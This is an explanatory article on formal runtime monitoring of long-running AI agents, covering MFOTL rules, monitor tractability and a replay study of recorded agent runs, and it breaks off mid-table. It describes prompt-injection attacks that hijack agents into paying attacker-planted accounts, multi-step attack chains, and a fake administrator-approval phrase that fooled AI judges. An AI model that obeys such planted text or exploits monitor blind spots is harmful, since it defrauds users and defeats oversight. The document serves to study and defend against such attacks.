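# Expressiveness and tractability of rules for long-running AI agents

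## Agents, event logs and rules about the past

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are programs that do things like send an email, pay a bill or delete a file. Many of the rules people want agents to follow depend on what happened earlier. For example, an agent might have the rule "Refund an order only if someone approved that order." The refund itself doesn't show whether the order was approved, and the approval may have happened months earlier. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks running systems against written rules, dealt with conditions like this well before language models existed. Its rule languages differ in expressiveness, meaning what a rule can state, and in tractability, meaning how much time and memory a program needs to check the rule. Rules in more expressive languages usually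 take more time or memory to check, and some highly expressive languages can state rules that no program can check at all.

Agents that keep working for a user over long periods became a consumer product in the autumn of 2026. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI's competing agents, Dots, browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. In December, the company extended them from its $100-a-month subscribers to those who pay $20, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants with "ongoing responsibilities". In one example, a dot notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks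 the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Even this small errand involves a rule about the past, because the dot may start the request only if the user has already approved it.

### Events, logs and monitors

A tool call consists of a tool's name and the values the model fills in, such as "refund" with order number 18. The software around the model runs the tool and returns the result to the model. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's observable behaviour as a sequence of user messages, model messages, tool calls and tool results. Their monitors use only this sequence, which excludes the model's internal reasoning.

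The log is the sequence of events so far in a run. It is always finite, although the run may go on indefinitely. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), an event has five parts: an identifier, the source that produced it, its kind, a timestamp and its data. Most rules need only a name, some data values and a time, so refund(18) at 09:06 can stand for a refund on order 18.

A request and its effect are separate events. Ferrando points out that if something stops a refund before the money moves, the attempt still belongs in the audit record but not among the completed effects. If a log uses the same name for the request and the effect, every rule about refunds is ambiguous.

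A monitor is a program that reads events one by one and reports whether the log violates a rule. Each event updates the monitor's internal state and may produce a verdict. A monitor can run online, while the agent acts, or offline, on a stored log. Both modes can process the same events, but an offline verdict comes too late to prevent anything in the logged run.

*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a monitor for logs with data and timestamps. In a small example from the paper, a rule caps each user's withdrawals at $10,000 in any 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and another $6,000 on day 30. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60. MonPoly reports a single violation, on day 30, with Alice's name and the sum of $12,000. Charlie's withdrawals total $11,000, but they are 40 days apart, so no 30-day window contains both.

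### From databases to agents

The logic behind such rules was first used for databases. An integrity constraint is a condition that a database must satisfy after every update, and some constraints concern change over time, such as a requirement that a salary never falls. Chomicki (1995), in *Efficient checking of temporal integrity constraints using bounded history encoding*, showed how to check constraints about past states without storing the whole history, by adding tables that hold only what the constraints need. Chomicki and Toman (1997) argued that temporal logic suits this work because its operators hide explicit references to time. Constraints can then be enforced efficiently using stored auxiliary information, which is not true of more general languages with explicit time.

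*Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) extended Chomicki's approach to a larger part of metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which combines variables, temporal operators and time limits. *Monitoring security policies with metric first-order temporal logic* (Basin, Klaedtke and Müller, 2010) expressed a range of security policies in MFOTL. One was the Chinese Wall policy, which forbids a consultant who has seen one client's files from opening those of a competitor. Another was separation of duty, which forbids any one person from performing both of two sensitive steps.

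In 2025 and 2026 researchers turned to the tool calls of language-model agents. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce such rules, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Rules about events over the past several months are therefore mostly new for agents, although the logic for them is old.

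Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through the monitor MonPoly. Run 395 contains a database search, a read, a confirmation of a deletion and the deletion itself. The researchers discard the first two calls and record the others as approval(395) and destructive(395). Their rule requires an approval before any destructive action, so the monitor reports no violation. Run 0 contains a data export without an approval, so a similar rule for exports fires. In this simplest version the number identifies only the run, so an approval for one file would also cover the deletion of another in the same run. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a similar exercise with simulated missions, in which each MFOTL rule fired on exactly the attacks it was meant to detect.

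### The operators, with an agent rule for each

A formula in MFOTL combines statements about events with the usual logical symbols: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then", ∀ for "for all" and ∃ for "there is". The temporal operators connect what holds now with what held earlier or will hold later. "Now" means the position in the log at which the formula is evaluated.

| Element | Meaning | Agent rule in words | Formula |
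|---|---|---|---|
| once | ONCE A: A holds now or held at some earlier position | The agent sends email only after the user has connected a mailbox | `ALWAYS (send_email → ONCE connect_mailbox)` |
| since | A SINCE B: B held at some position up to now, and A has held at every position after it | The agent browses only if the user has given permission and has not revoked it since | `ALWAYS (browse → (¬revoke SINCE permit))` |
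| always | ALWAYS A: A holds now and at every later position | The agent never changes the account password | `ALWAYS ¬change_password` |
| eventually | EVENTUALLY A: A holds now or at some later position | Every booking that the agent starts ends in a confirmation or a cancellation | `ALWAYS (start_booking → EVENTUALLY (confirm ∨ cancel))` |
| window | Limits how far back or ahead an operator looks | A purchase needs consent from the last 24 hours | `ALWAYS (purchase → ONCE[0,24h] consent)` |
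| variable | Stands for any data value | The agent deletes a file only after an approval of that same file | `ALWAYS ∀f. (delete(f) → ONCE approve(f))` |

The browsing rule shows why "since" is needed. If the rule used ONCE permit instead, withdrawing permission would have no effect, because the earlier permission would still be in the log.

All the formulas except the last are propositional, meaning they use a fixed, finite list of yes-or-no facts. The last, the file rule, is first-order because its variable f ranges over every file that might appear, including files created after the rule is written. In *Runtime verification*, Havelund and Peled call first-order monitoring "drastically more challenging". An agent that serves many people can hardly avoid first-order rules, because rules about each user's orders or files need variables.

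### Syntax and meaning of MFOTL

Basin and colleagues start their definition with a log whose positions are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each position i has a whole-number timestamp τᵢ and a collection of events. Timestamps never decrease, and every timestamp is eventually followed by a larger one. Two positions can share a timestamp and still have an order, which matters when a clock is too coarse to separate two quick actions.

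A formula is true or false at a position i, given a valuation, that is, a choice of a value for each free variable. An interval I restricts the distance in time; a square bracket includes the end point and a round one excludes it, so [0,24h) covers every age below 24 hours. The basic formulas and operators are these:

- r(t₁, …, tₙ) is true at i if position i contains an event with the name r and those values. The comparisons t = t′ and t < t′ have their ordinary meaning.
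- ¬A, A ∧ B and ∃x. A mean what they mean in ordinary first-order logic.
- PREVIOUS[I] A is true at i if there is a position i − 1, A is true there, and τᵢ − τᵢ₋₁ lies in I. NEXT[I] A is its mirror image for position i + 1.
- A SINCE[I] B is true at i if there is a position j ≤ i where B is true, τᵢ − τⱼ lies in I, and A is true at every k with j < k ≤ i.
- A UNTIL[I] B is true at i if there is a position j ≥ i where B is true, τⱼ − τᵢ lies in I, and A is true at every k with i ≤ k < j.

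The other operators are shorthand. ONCE[I] A stands for true SINCE[I] A, and EVENTUALLY[I] A stands for true UNTIL[I] A. ALWAYS[I] A stands for ¬EVENTUALLY[I] ¬A, which means that A holds at every later position within the interval. An operator written without an interval has the interval [0,∞).

A log with approve(17) at position 0, refund(17) at position 1 and refund(18) at position 2 violates the refund rule, `ALWAYS ∀o. (refund(o) → ONCE approve(o))`. At position 1, refund(o) is true only for o = 17, and ONCE approve(17) is also true because approve(17) occurred at position 0. At position 2, refund(o) is true for o = 18, but approve(18) does not occur at any position up to 2, so the implication fails.

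MonPoly reaches the same answer by searching for violations. It drops the outer ALWAYS and ∀ and checks each position for values that satisfy the negation, refund(o) ∧ ¬ONCE approve(o). Here it finds o = 18, so the person reading the report learns which order to investigate.

### An example service with five rules

If a company runs one agent service for 100,000 users, and the log gains 50 actions per user per day, with one event per action and one event per position, it grows by 5 million events a day. That is about 58 a second on average, and 1.825 billion a year. The count includes actions by both the users, such as approving or complaining, and the agent. Basin and colleagues recount a study with Google that monitored more than 26 billion events from two years, or about 13 billion a year, roughly seven times the service's rate, though they checked those logs offline and in slices.

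The company wants five rules.

- R1: no refund on an order without an earlier approval of that order.
  `ALWAYS ∀o. (refund(o) → ONCE approve(o))`
- R2: at most 3 payments per user in 24 hours.
  `ALWAYS ∀u ∀c. ((c ← CNT p; u ONCE[0,24h) pay(u,p)) → c ≤ 3)`
- R3: nothing that the agent reads from one user's files goes to another user.
  `ALWAYS ∀u ∀v ∀x. ((send(v,x) ∧ ONCE read(u,x)) → u = v)`
- R4: the service carries out every deletion request within 30 days.
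  `ALWAYS ∀q. (ask_deletion(q) → EVENTUALLY[0,30d] deleted(q))`
- R5: every complaint eventually gets an answer.
  `ALWAYS ∀k. (complain(k) → EVENTUALLY answer(k))`

R1 has the same form as the approval rule of Kekatos and colleagues, with the order in place of the run. ONCE includes the present, but each position holds only one event, so the approval has to come before the refund. One approval covers any number of refunds on the same order, so the company needs a different formula if it wants a new approval for each refund.

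R2 uses a counting operator, CNT, which MonPoly adds to the basic logic. For each user u, the part in the inner brackets collects the payments p that are less than 24 hours old and calls their count c. The rule needs the payment number p because MFOTL works with sets, so two $20 payments logged only as pay(u,20) would count as one. The basic logic can also state R2, though more clumsily, by saying that no user ever has four different payments p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ that each satisfy ONCE[0,24h) pay(u,pᵢ). That version grows with the limit, so a cap of 300 payments would need 301 payment variables.

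In R3, read(u,x) means that the agent reads item x from a file of user u, and send(v,x) means that it sends item x to user v. The formula compares the two users however much time passes between the reading and the sending. It also assumes that the item keeps the same label x throughout, which is a strong assumption for a language model that summarises and rephrases what it reads.

R4 and R5 concern future events. The letter q stands for the number assigned to a deletion request, and k for the number assigned to a complaint. The term deleted(q) records a completed deletion, not a tool call requesting one.

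### Safety and liveness

When the agent refunds an unapproved order, the log shows a violation of R1 from that moment, and no later event can undo it. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, meaning that every run that breaks the rule has some finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. A rule is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the rule. These are technical terms that don't rank rules by importance, and a liveness rule may matter more to a company's customers than all its safety rules together.

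Many rules combine safety and liveness. In "Every complaint eventually gets an answer, and no answer goes out before a person has reviewed it", the first half is a liveness property and the second is a safety property. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows how to split a property specified by an automaton into a safety part and a liveness part that together are equivalent to the original.

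R1, R2 and R3 are safety properties, and a violation of any of them can be detected at the event that causes it. R4 is also a safety property, despite the EVENTUALLY in its formula. If a user asks for a deletion on 1 March, the violation is final as soon as the log contains an event with a timestamp more than 30 days later and no deletion before that event.

Basin and colleagues turn this observation into a condition on the formula. A rule is a safety property if it has the form ALWAYS A and every operator in A that refers to the future has a finite window. R1 to R4 all have this form. The condition does not capture every safety property that MFOTL can express, whereas in propositional temporal logic every safety property can be written as ALWAYS A, where A refers only to the past.

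R5 falls outside the condition because its EVENTUALLY has no time window, so MonPoly rejects the formula before reading any events. However long a complaint has gone unanswered, even two years, an answer could still arrive and satisfy the rule. No finite log can therefore violate R5, and a monitor that reports only violations will never report one, even if the company has stopped answering complaints.

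## Deciding how much a rule has to say

R5 can be written in one short line of MFOTL, but no finite log can violate it. A language may therefore be able to state a rule that a monitor can't check. Whoever writes a rule has to start by working out what it must state. Some rules need only the current tool call. Others need memory, variables, a clock, arithmetic or recursion, and a few depend on information that no log of a single run contains.

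| Level | What it adds | A rule that needs it | Service rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single call | A test of the current call | No single payment exceeds $500 | |
| 2. Propositional temporal rules | Memory of a fixed list of facts | The agent browses only if the user has given permission and has not revoked it since | |
| 3. Variables | Users, orders and other data values | No refund on an order without an approval of that order | R1, R3, R5 |
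| 4. Windows | Elapsed time | An export needs consent from the last 24 hours | R4 |
| 5. Aggregates | Counts, sums, averages | At most 3 payments per user in 24 hours | R2 |
| 6. Recursion | Chains of any length | A sub-agent spends a user's money only if a chain of delegations leads from that user to it | |
| 7. Several runs | Comparison of one run with another | What the agent tells Ben does not depend on Ana's files | |
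| 8. Meaning | Judgements about text | The agent never emails personal data to an unapproved recipient | |

The order is partly a convenience, because variables and windows are independent. Past-time metric temporal logic has windows but no variables. The monitor DejaVu has variables but, in its basic version, no windows, so *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* found it suitable only for the untimed part of a mission's rules.

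### From single calls to finite automata

A test of the current call can cap a payment or block a tool outright, because it needs only the tool's name and the values passed to it. It cannot enforce the browsing rule, because a call to the browser looks the same whether the user gave permission an hour ago or has just withdrawn it.

A monitor can check some rules about past events with very little memory. For `¬revoke SINCE permit`, it stores one bit. After each event, the new bit is true if the event is permit, or if the old bit was true and the event is not revoke. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) describes monitors for past-time rules that store one truth value for each temporal operator without a window. A rule with k such operators therefore has at most 2ᵏ combinations of stored values, however long the log becomes. Such a monitor is a finite automaton, a machine with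 a fixed, finite set of states and one move per event.

### Why orders and users need variables

No finite automaton can check R1, even one that can read order numbers. Suppose an automaton with m states checks R1 correctly. Take n different orders, where 2ⁿ > m. For each set of these orders, there is a log that contains approvals for exactly the orders in the set and nothing else. There are 2ⁿ such sets, more than the automaton has states, so the logs for two different sets, S and T, must leave it in the same state.

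Since S and T differ, some order o belongs to only one of them, say S. If we append refund(o) to both logs, the log for S still satisfies R1, because it contains an approval of o, but the log for T violates it. The automaton was in the same state after both original logs and then reads the same event, so it gives both extended logs the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

So n orders require at least 2ⁿ states, which is more than a million for 20 orders. A service that keeps taking new orders will eventually need more states than any finite automaton has. *Efficient runtime verification of first order temporal properties* makes the same distinction in terms of memory. Propositional monitoring needs a fixed amount, whereas a first-order monitor may have to handle more data values as the log grows.

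Two bank runs that Kekatos and colleagues describe show why this matters for security. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier that appears in the transaction history. In the other, it goes to an account number that an attacker planted in an email. If a rule sees only the names of the calls, the two logs are identical, and no propositional rule over those names can separate them. A variable for the payee can:

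`ALWAYS ∀p. (transfer(p) → ONCE known_payee(p))`

Here known_payee(p) records that a lookup returned p as an earlier sender or recipient.

If the entities are few and the rule's author knows them all in advance, variables are only shorthand. Suppose a company has five bank accounts and wants an approval before the first transfer from each. It can write five propositional rules, one per account, and the monitor then stores five bits, so it has 32 possible states. A rule about ordered pairs needs a copy for each pair, which is 20 copies for five accounts but almost 10 billion for 100,000 users.

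*Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) mentions an earlier monitor that relies on this translation into propositional logic and requires a fixed, finite set of values. The paper notes that the translation is impossible when variables range over an infinite domain. R1 is such a case in practice, because new orders keep arriving.

### Elapsed time

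Kekatos and colleagues also wrote small logs by hand to test a rule that an export needs consent from the last 24 hours. An export made 12 hours after consent satisfied the rule, and one made 48 hours after consent violated it. In a third log, an export made 10 hours after a fresh consent satisfied the rule again. The first two logs contain the same events in the same order and differ only in their timestamps, so a formula without time windows must give both the same verdict. R4 needs a window for the same reason, but its 30 days run forward from the request.

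A time window also changes what the monitor stores. In the construction from *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring*, the monitor has to keep a set of marked time points for a windowed operator, rather than a single truth value.

### Counts and sums

The version of R2 with four payment variables can do without a counting operator only because its limit is a fixed number. The rule "No user gets more refunds than they have placed orders" compares two counts that can both grow for as long as the service runs, so no fixed list of variables is long enough to express it.

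The 2015 paper adds aggregation operators to MFOTL and models them on SQL, the standard query language for databases. CNT counts, SUM adds, and MIN, MAX and AVG find the smallest, largest and average value. Its first example caps each user's credit card withdrawals at $10,000 in 31 days:

`ALWAYS ∀u ∀s. ([SUM_a a. ONCE[0,31) withdraw(u,a)](s; u) → s ≤ 10000)`

The formula in square brackets collects the withdrawals that are less than 31 days old. The subscript a is the quantity to add, and the a after it marks that variable as internal to the brackets. In the round brackets, s receives the sum and u is the grouping variable, which gives each user a separate sum. R2 in the same notation is:

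`ALWAYS ∀u ∀c. ([CNT_p p. ONCE[0,24h) pay(u,p)](c; u) → c ≤ 3)`

Suppose Ana makes payments 1, 2 and 3 at 09:00, 13:00 and 20:00. Ben makes payment 4 at 21:00, and Ana makes payment 5 at 08:00 the next morning. At that moment the ONCE part yields five pairs: (Ana,1), (Ana,2), (Ana,3), (Ana,5) and (Ben,4). Grouping by user gives counts of 4 for Ana and 1 for Ben, so payment 5, Ana's fourth, violates R2. If Ana had waited until 09:00, payment 1 would have been exactly 24 hours old and outside the window, and her count would have been 3.

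The definition merges equal values, which can easily lead to mistakes when writing such rules. R2 counts payment numbers for this reason. Basin and colleagues point out that adding a timestamp to each event is only a partial remedy, because two equal withdrawals with the same timestamp would still merge.

The other is that a user with no events in the window gets no count, rather than a count of zero. This is harmless in R2, but it breaks rules that set a minimum. If the company wants every user to receive at least one security notice in 30 days and writes this as "count ≥ 1", the monitor will never report a user who received none. To catch these users, the rule has to combine a list of users with `¬ONCE[0,30d] notice(u)`.

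Calendar days are a simpler alternative to a sliding window. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies rules in which a trusted clock assigns each payment to a day and the monitor keeps one counter for each recipient and day. Ray adds these counters to the rule language because registers that only store data values cannot count. A daily limit of three would allow a user to make three payments at 23:00 and three more at 00:30, whereas R2, which uses a sliding window, would report the fourth. The sliding window uses more memory, which may be a reason to accept the daily limit.

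### Chains of delegation

Agents can hand tasks to other agents. Suppose Ana lets a planning agent act for her, and the planner passes a purchase on to a buying agent. To check that the buyer may spend Ana's money, a monitor has to find a chain of delegations from Ana to the buyer. A chain of two links is easy to state in MFOTL:

`∃t. ONCE (delegate(t,v) ∧ ONCE delegate(u,t))`

Each further link needs another variable, so a formula of this kind covers chains only up to the length its author foresaw. The general relation, "reachable by some number of links", is the transitive closure of delegation. Logicians have proved that ordinary first-order logic cannot express transitive closure. Zingg, Krstić and colleagues, in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*, conjecture that MFOTL cannot either, and extend it with a definition that may refer to itself. One of their examples concerns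 processes that start other processes. With delegation in its place, the formula that finds violations is:

`LETPAST chain(u,v) := delegate(u,v) ∨ PREVIOUS chain(u,v) ∨ ∃t. (PREVIOUS chain(u,t) ∧ delegate(t,v)) IN spend(v,u) ∧ ¬chain(u,v)`

A pair is in the chain table if the current event is a direct delegation between the two, if the pair was already in the table at the previous position, or if the current event adds a link to the end of an existing chain and so connects them. After delegate(Ana, planner), the table holds (Ana, planner). After delegate(planner, buyer), it also holds (planner, buyer) and (Ana, buyer). The buyer may now spend Ana's money, but spending Ben's would violate the rule.

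The formula finds only chains whose links occur in order. If the planner had appointed the buyer before Ana appointed the planner, the formula would not connect Ana to the buyer. That seems right for permissions, since the planner would have had nothing to pass on at the time. For logs whose events arrive out of order, Zingg and colleagues give a longer formula that connects the links in any order.

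A definition that refers to itself needs a precise meaning. This is usually a fixpoint, a table that stays the same when one substitutes it for the defined name and evaluates the definition. Some definitions have no fixpoint, such as "p holds exactly when p does not hold", and others have many, such as "p holds exactly when p holds". Datalog, a database language built on recursive rules, has no notion of time and avoids these problems in other ways, for example by restricting negation. Zingg and colleagues require every self-reference to point strictly to the past. Each table then depends only on earlier tables, so there is exactly one fixpoint, even with negation. Self-reference to the future would bring back the problem with R5, because "p holds if q holds now or p holds at the next position" amounts to EVENTUALLY q.

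Recursion also closes a smaller gap at the propositional level, where temporal logic cannot state every condition that a finite automaton can check. A standard example is requiring something to hold at every even-numbered position, which an automaton can check with only two states. *An extension of first-order LTL with rules with application to runtime verification* adds recursive rules that close this gap and a similar one in first-order temporal logic.

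### Secrets and other comparisons between runs

R3 forbids the agent to send Ben an item that it read from Ana's files. Suppose that Ana's file lists a salary of $90,000 and the agent advises Ben to ask for $85,000. The agent has sent no item from the file, so R3 holds. Whether it has leaked anything depends on what it would have told Ben if Ana's file had listed $60,000. Ben learned nothing about Ana if the advice would still have been $85,000, but he learned a good deal if it would have been $55,000. The log is the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only this log has to give the same verdict.

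Security researchers call the stricter requirement noninterference. Under it, what one group of users does must have no effect on what another group observes. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses it as a leading example of a hyperproperty, a condition on a system's whole set of possible runs. The paper also describes a system that randomly outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A second system that always outputs the secret bit leaks it completely. Every run of the second system is also a possible run of the first, so a test that judges runs one at a time cannot accept the first system and reject the second.

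Ordinary temporal logics refer to one run at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, present HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers over whole runs. With π and π′ as two runs of the service, a version of the requirement for Ben is:

`∀π ∀π′. (ALWAYS same_input_Ben(π,π′) → ALWAYS same_output_Ben(π,π′))`

Some comparisons between runs become ordinary rules once a company merges its logs. Clarkson and Schneider distinguish a limit on the mean response time within each run from a limit on the mean over all runs. Only the first can be checked one run at a time. But if the company records every session in a single log, it can check the mean over the recorded sessions as it would any other aggregate. Merging doesn't help with noninterference, which also concerns runs that could have happened but didn't, so no number of recorded runs can prove that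 there is no leak. Two recorded runs in which Ben makes the same requests and gets different answers may point to a leak, though a language model can also answer the same request differently by chance.

### What a text means

"Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" contains a condition that neither the tool's name nor the form of its arguments settles. Someone or something has to judge the text. Once a classifier has labelled message x as personal, the label can enter the log as an ordinary event, and the rest of the rule needs only variables:

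`ALWAYS ∀v ∀x. ((send(v,x) ∧ personal(x)) → ONCE approve_recipient(v))`

The monitor evaluates this formula exactly, but its verdict is only as reliable as the label. Ray had 23 AI judges score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Depending on the judge, the chance of ranking a random violation above a random harmless instruction was 66% to 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a 16-token phrase that claimed an administrator's prior approval raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested with it. The judges saw the instructions without the context of a run, so these figures may not apply to a working service.

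Leaving out the judge also has a drawback, because the remaining rules can miss unsafe behavior. Kekatos and colleagues applied rules about action types and approvals to R-Judge, a benchmark in which most unsafe cases involve harms such as privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. R3 has the same problem whenever the agent paraphrases.

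### The lowest sufficient level

One good reason to state a rule with as few features as it needs is that even simple formal rules are hard to get right. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. Planning languages are not temporal logics, but someone writing a rule with nested windows, groups and recursive definitions has at least as many chances to write something they didn't intend.

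Simpler rules are also easier to analyse before deployment. A basic question is whether any sequence of events could violate a rule, because a rule that can't be violated has no effect. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every rule in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. The question is decidable if counters only go up and the monitor compares them only with constants. Such rules can still require authentication before access, cap spending per recipient and forbid sending anything after the user revokes access. Recursive rules fall well outside this decidable class. Zingg and colleagues show that their recursive definitions can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by running one step at each position in the log.

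The opposing argument starts with the fact that engineers keep the missing memory in ordinary code when the rule language is too weak. A rule might read "allow a refund if approved is true", with a separate program that sets the flag called approved. As written, the rule tests a single call, but whether it enforces R1 depends on that program. If the program sets the flag when a manager approves order 17 and never clears it, a refund on order 18 also goes through, and an auditor who reads only the rule couldn't tell. Kekatos and colleagues accept that enough custom code can reproduce a check on a finite history, but object that developers rewrite such code for each application and that it is hard to audit, reuse or verify.

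*Tether* (2026) takes a middle way for coding agents. Its policies are programs with memory, and its developers use Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove that these programs satisfy stated safety conditions. On two benchmarks, it caught every violation in the runs whose actions it could model, with false alarms in 2.3% to 5.0% of cases. Because of the proof, an auditor can focus on the safety conditions rather than the code, but those conditions still have to express what the company wants.

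Writing a rule at too low a level of expressiveness is a mistake even when no code is hidden. *Symbolic Monitoring against Specifications Parametric in Time and Data* (2019) remarks that expressiveness achieved through an elaborate encoding is hardly of practical use. A payment cap of 300 written with 301 payment variables is an example. The sensible choice is the lowest level at which the formula contains everything the rule has to remember and a person can still read it. For the service, this means using a variable for the order in R1, although a flag would look simpler, and a count in R2, although four payment variables would be enough.

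## Checking that the log records what the rule needs

The order variable in R1 is useless if the service logs approvals without an order number. Whoever writes a rule therefore has to check it against the log format before relying on any verdict.

### When two logs look the same to the monitor

A monitor rarely reads the whole log. A filter in front of it may drop some events and remove fields from others, to protect privacy or save work. Ferrando states what has to survive this filtering. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives when the full log is τ, and let b(τ) be the correct verdict on τ. The monitor has enough information if every two logs τ and τ′ that the service can produce satisfy this condition:

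`obs(τ) = obs(τ′) → b(τ) = b(τ′)`

The rule must give the same verdict to any two logs that produce the same observation, so that each observation has exactly one correct verdict. Otherwise, two logs with different correct verdicts produce the same observation, and any monitor is wrong about one of them.

R1 fails the condition when the approval event loses its order number:

| Full log | What the monitor receives | Correct verdict |
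|---|---|---|
| approve(17), refund(17) | approve, refund(17) | R1 holds |
| approve(18), refund(17) | approve, refund(17) | R1 is violated |

A more expressive rule language or more memory would not help. The monitor can reject both refunds, which blocks a legitimate one, or accept both, which lets an unapproved one through. The monitor can still detect some violations. Each approval covers one order, so a log with one approval and refunds on two different orders must violate R1, although the log does not show which refund lacked approval.

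Ferrando produced the same failure in a test with an agent that reports security incidents and needs a separate approval for each one. With the incident identifiers in place, the monitors blocked all six unsafe report requests and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando erased the identifiers from the approval monitor's input, the monitor allowed a report on incident B after an approval for incident A. When that monitor received only the events from the reporting tool, it received no approvals and blocked both safe requests.

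Whether a field is necessary depends on the service as well as the rule. If the company kept a separate log for each order, the approval would not need an order number. Filtering can also change what a time limit means. If a rule requires an approval within the last six events, dropping harmless events makes an old approval look recent. R2 and R4 avoid this problem because they measure time in hours and days.

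Similarly, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a log format lacks a field that a rule requires, the rule is undecidable from the log, however many events the log contains.

### Replaying recorded agent runs

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well three existing collections of agent recordings support rules about the past. AgentDojo covers banking, workplace chat, travel and office tasks. It contains runs in which attackers try to hijack an agent through the material it reads, along with harmless runs of the same tasks. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a chain of innocent-looking tool calls leads to a harmful last step. R-Judge mostly concerns harmful text.

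The researchers ran no agents. A script sorted the recorded tool calls into classes by keywords in the tools' names, such as "delete" or "transfer". It recognised approvals in the same way, by words such as "confirm" and "approve". The researchers then checked five generic rules, each of which requires an approval before a certain class of action. For AgentDojo, their main analysis used runs by a May 2024 version of GPT-4o without any defences:

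| Action that requires an earlier approval | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying data, such as deleting or cancelling | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Switching off a protection | 0% | 0% |
| Moving money | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Operating a device or changing settings | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Any of the five | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The last row represents 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks and 36 of 123 benign runs. Because there were so few benign runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. On STAC, the rules flagged the harmful last step in 347 of 483 chains (71.8%). MonPoly and two other monitors, including one with a machine-checked algorithm, all reported the same 347 violations, so a bug in a single monitor is unlikely to explain the result. STAC contains no benign runs, so it can't be used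 to measure the false alarm rate.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call. But the rules also fire on ordinary payments and emails, so harmless steps in the user's own task may have triggered some of the early alarms.

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the five rules could help people choose runs to review but are too imprecise to block actions. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs, because both attacks and legitimate tasks usually involve paying someone.

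### Why the rules tested only the type of action

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o contains an approval event. The researchers found approvals in only 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. To find an unapproved payment, a monitor looks for events that satisfy this formula:

`financial(a) ∧ ¬ONCE approved(a)`

If the log never contains an approval, the second half is always true and the formula reduces to financial(a). A filter with no memory that flags every payment would give the same verdicts. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well approval rules work when a log does contain approvals. The recorded runs can't be used to test time limits either, because none of the three collections has timestamps, so the researchers wrote the logs for the 24-hour consent rule by hand.

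A better log format alone would not have added user approvals to AgentDojo's runs. An approval answers something the agent has proposed, but each run has only one user message, which states the task at the start. STAC averages 2.61 user messages per chain, so approvals are possible there. A strict search of the users' messages found words that grant permission in 39 chains, but these words came before the harmful step in only three of them.

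For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from tau-bench, a benchmark of customer service for airlines and shops. Its instructions require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing any data. The average run has 7.08 user messages. In 1,039 runs, or 52.5%, the user gave permission before the change. Only 88.7% of the runs contain a change, so the user gave permission in about 59% of the runs that do. Approvals are therefore common where the agent has to ask for them. However, tau-bench contains no attacks, so these runs can't be used to measure how many attacks an approval rule would catch.

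Even in tau-bench, the user's permission appears only in the text of the conversation, and none of the 26 tools records it as an event. To check R1 on such a log, a program would have to work out which order the user meant and turn "yes, go ahead" into approve(17).

Inferring events from names or text is also error-prone. In the first version of the script, the keyword "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, also matched "slack". The script therefore counted 595 calls that added or removed Slack users as approvals, which stopped the rules from raising alarms for the rest of those runs. After the researchers corrected this and a similar error with read-only tools, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1% and false alarms fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. A service that logs each approval as a separate event avoids this guesswork.

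### What a variable for the payee added

AgentDojo records some relevant history, such as the payees in a user's past transactions. Kekatos and colleagues used it to test the payee rule, which allows a transfer only to someone who appears in that history. A similar rule for the office tasks allows an email only to an address that an earlier tool result listed as a contact.

| Tasks | What the rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
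|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any unapproved payment | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
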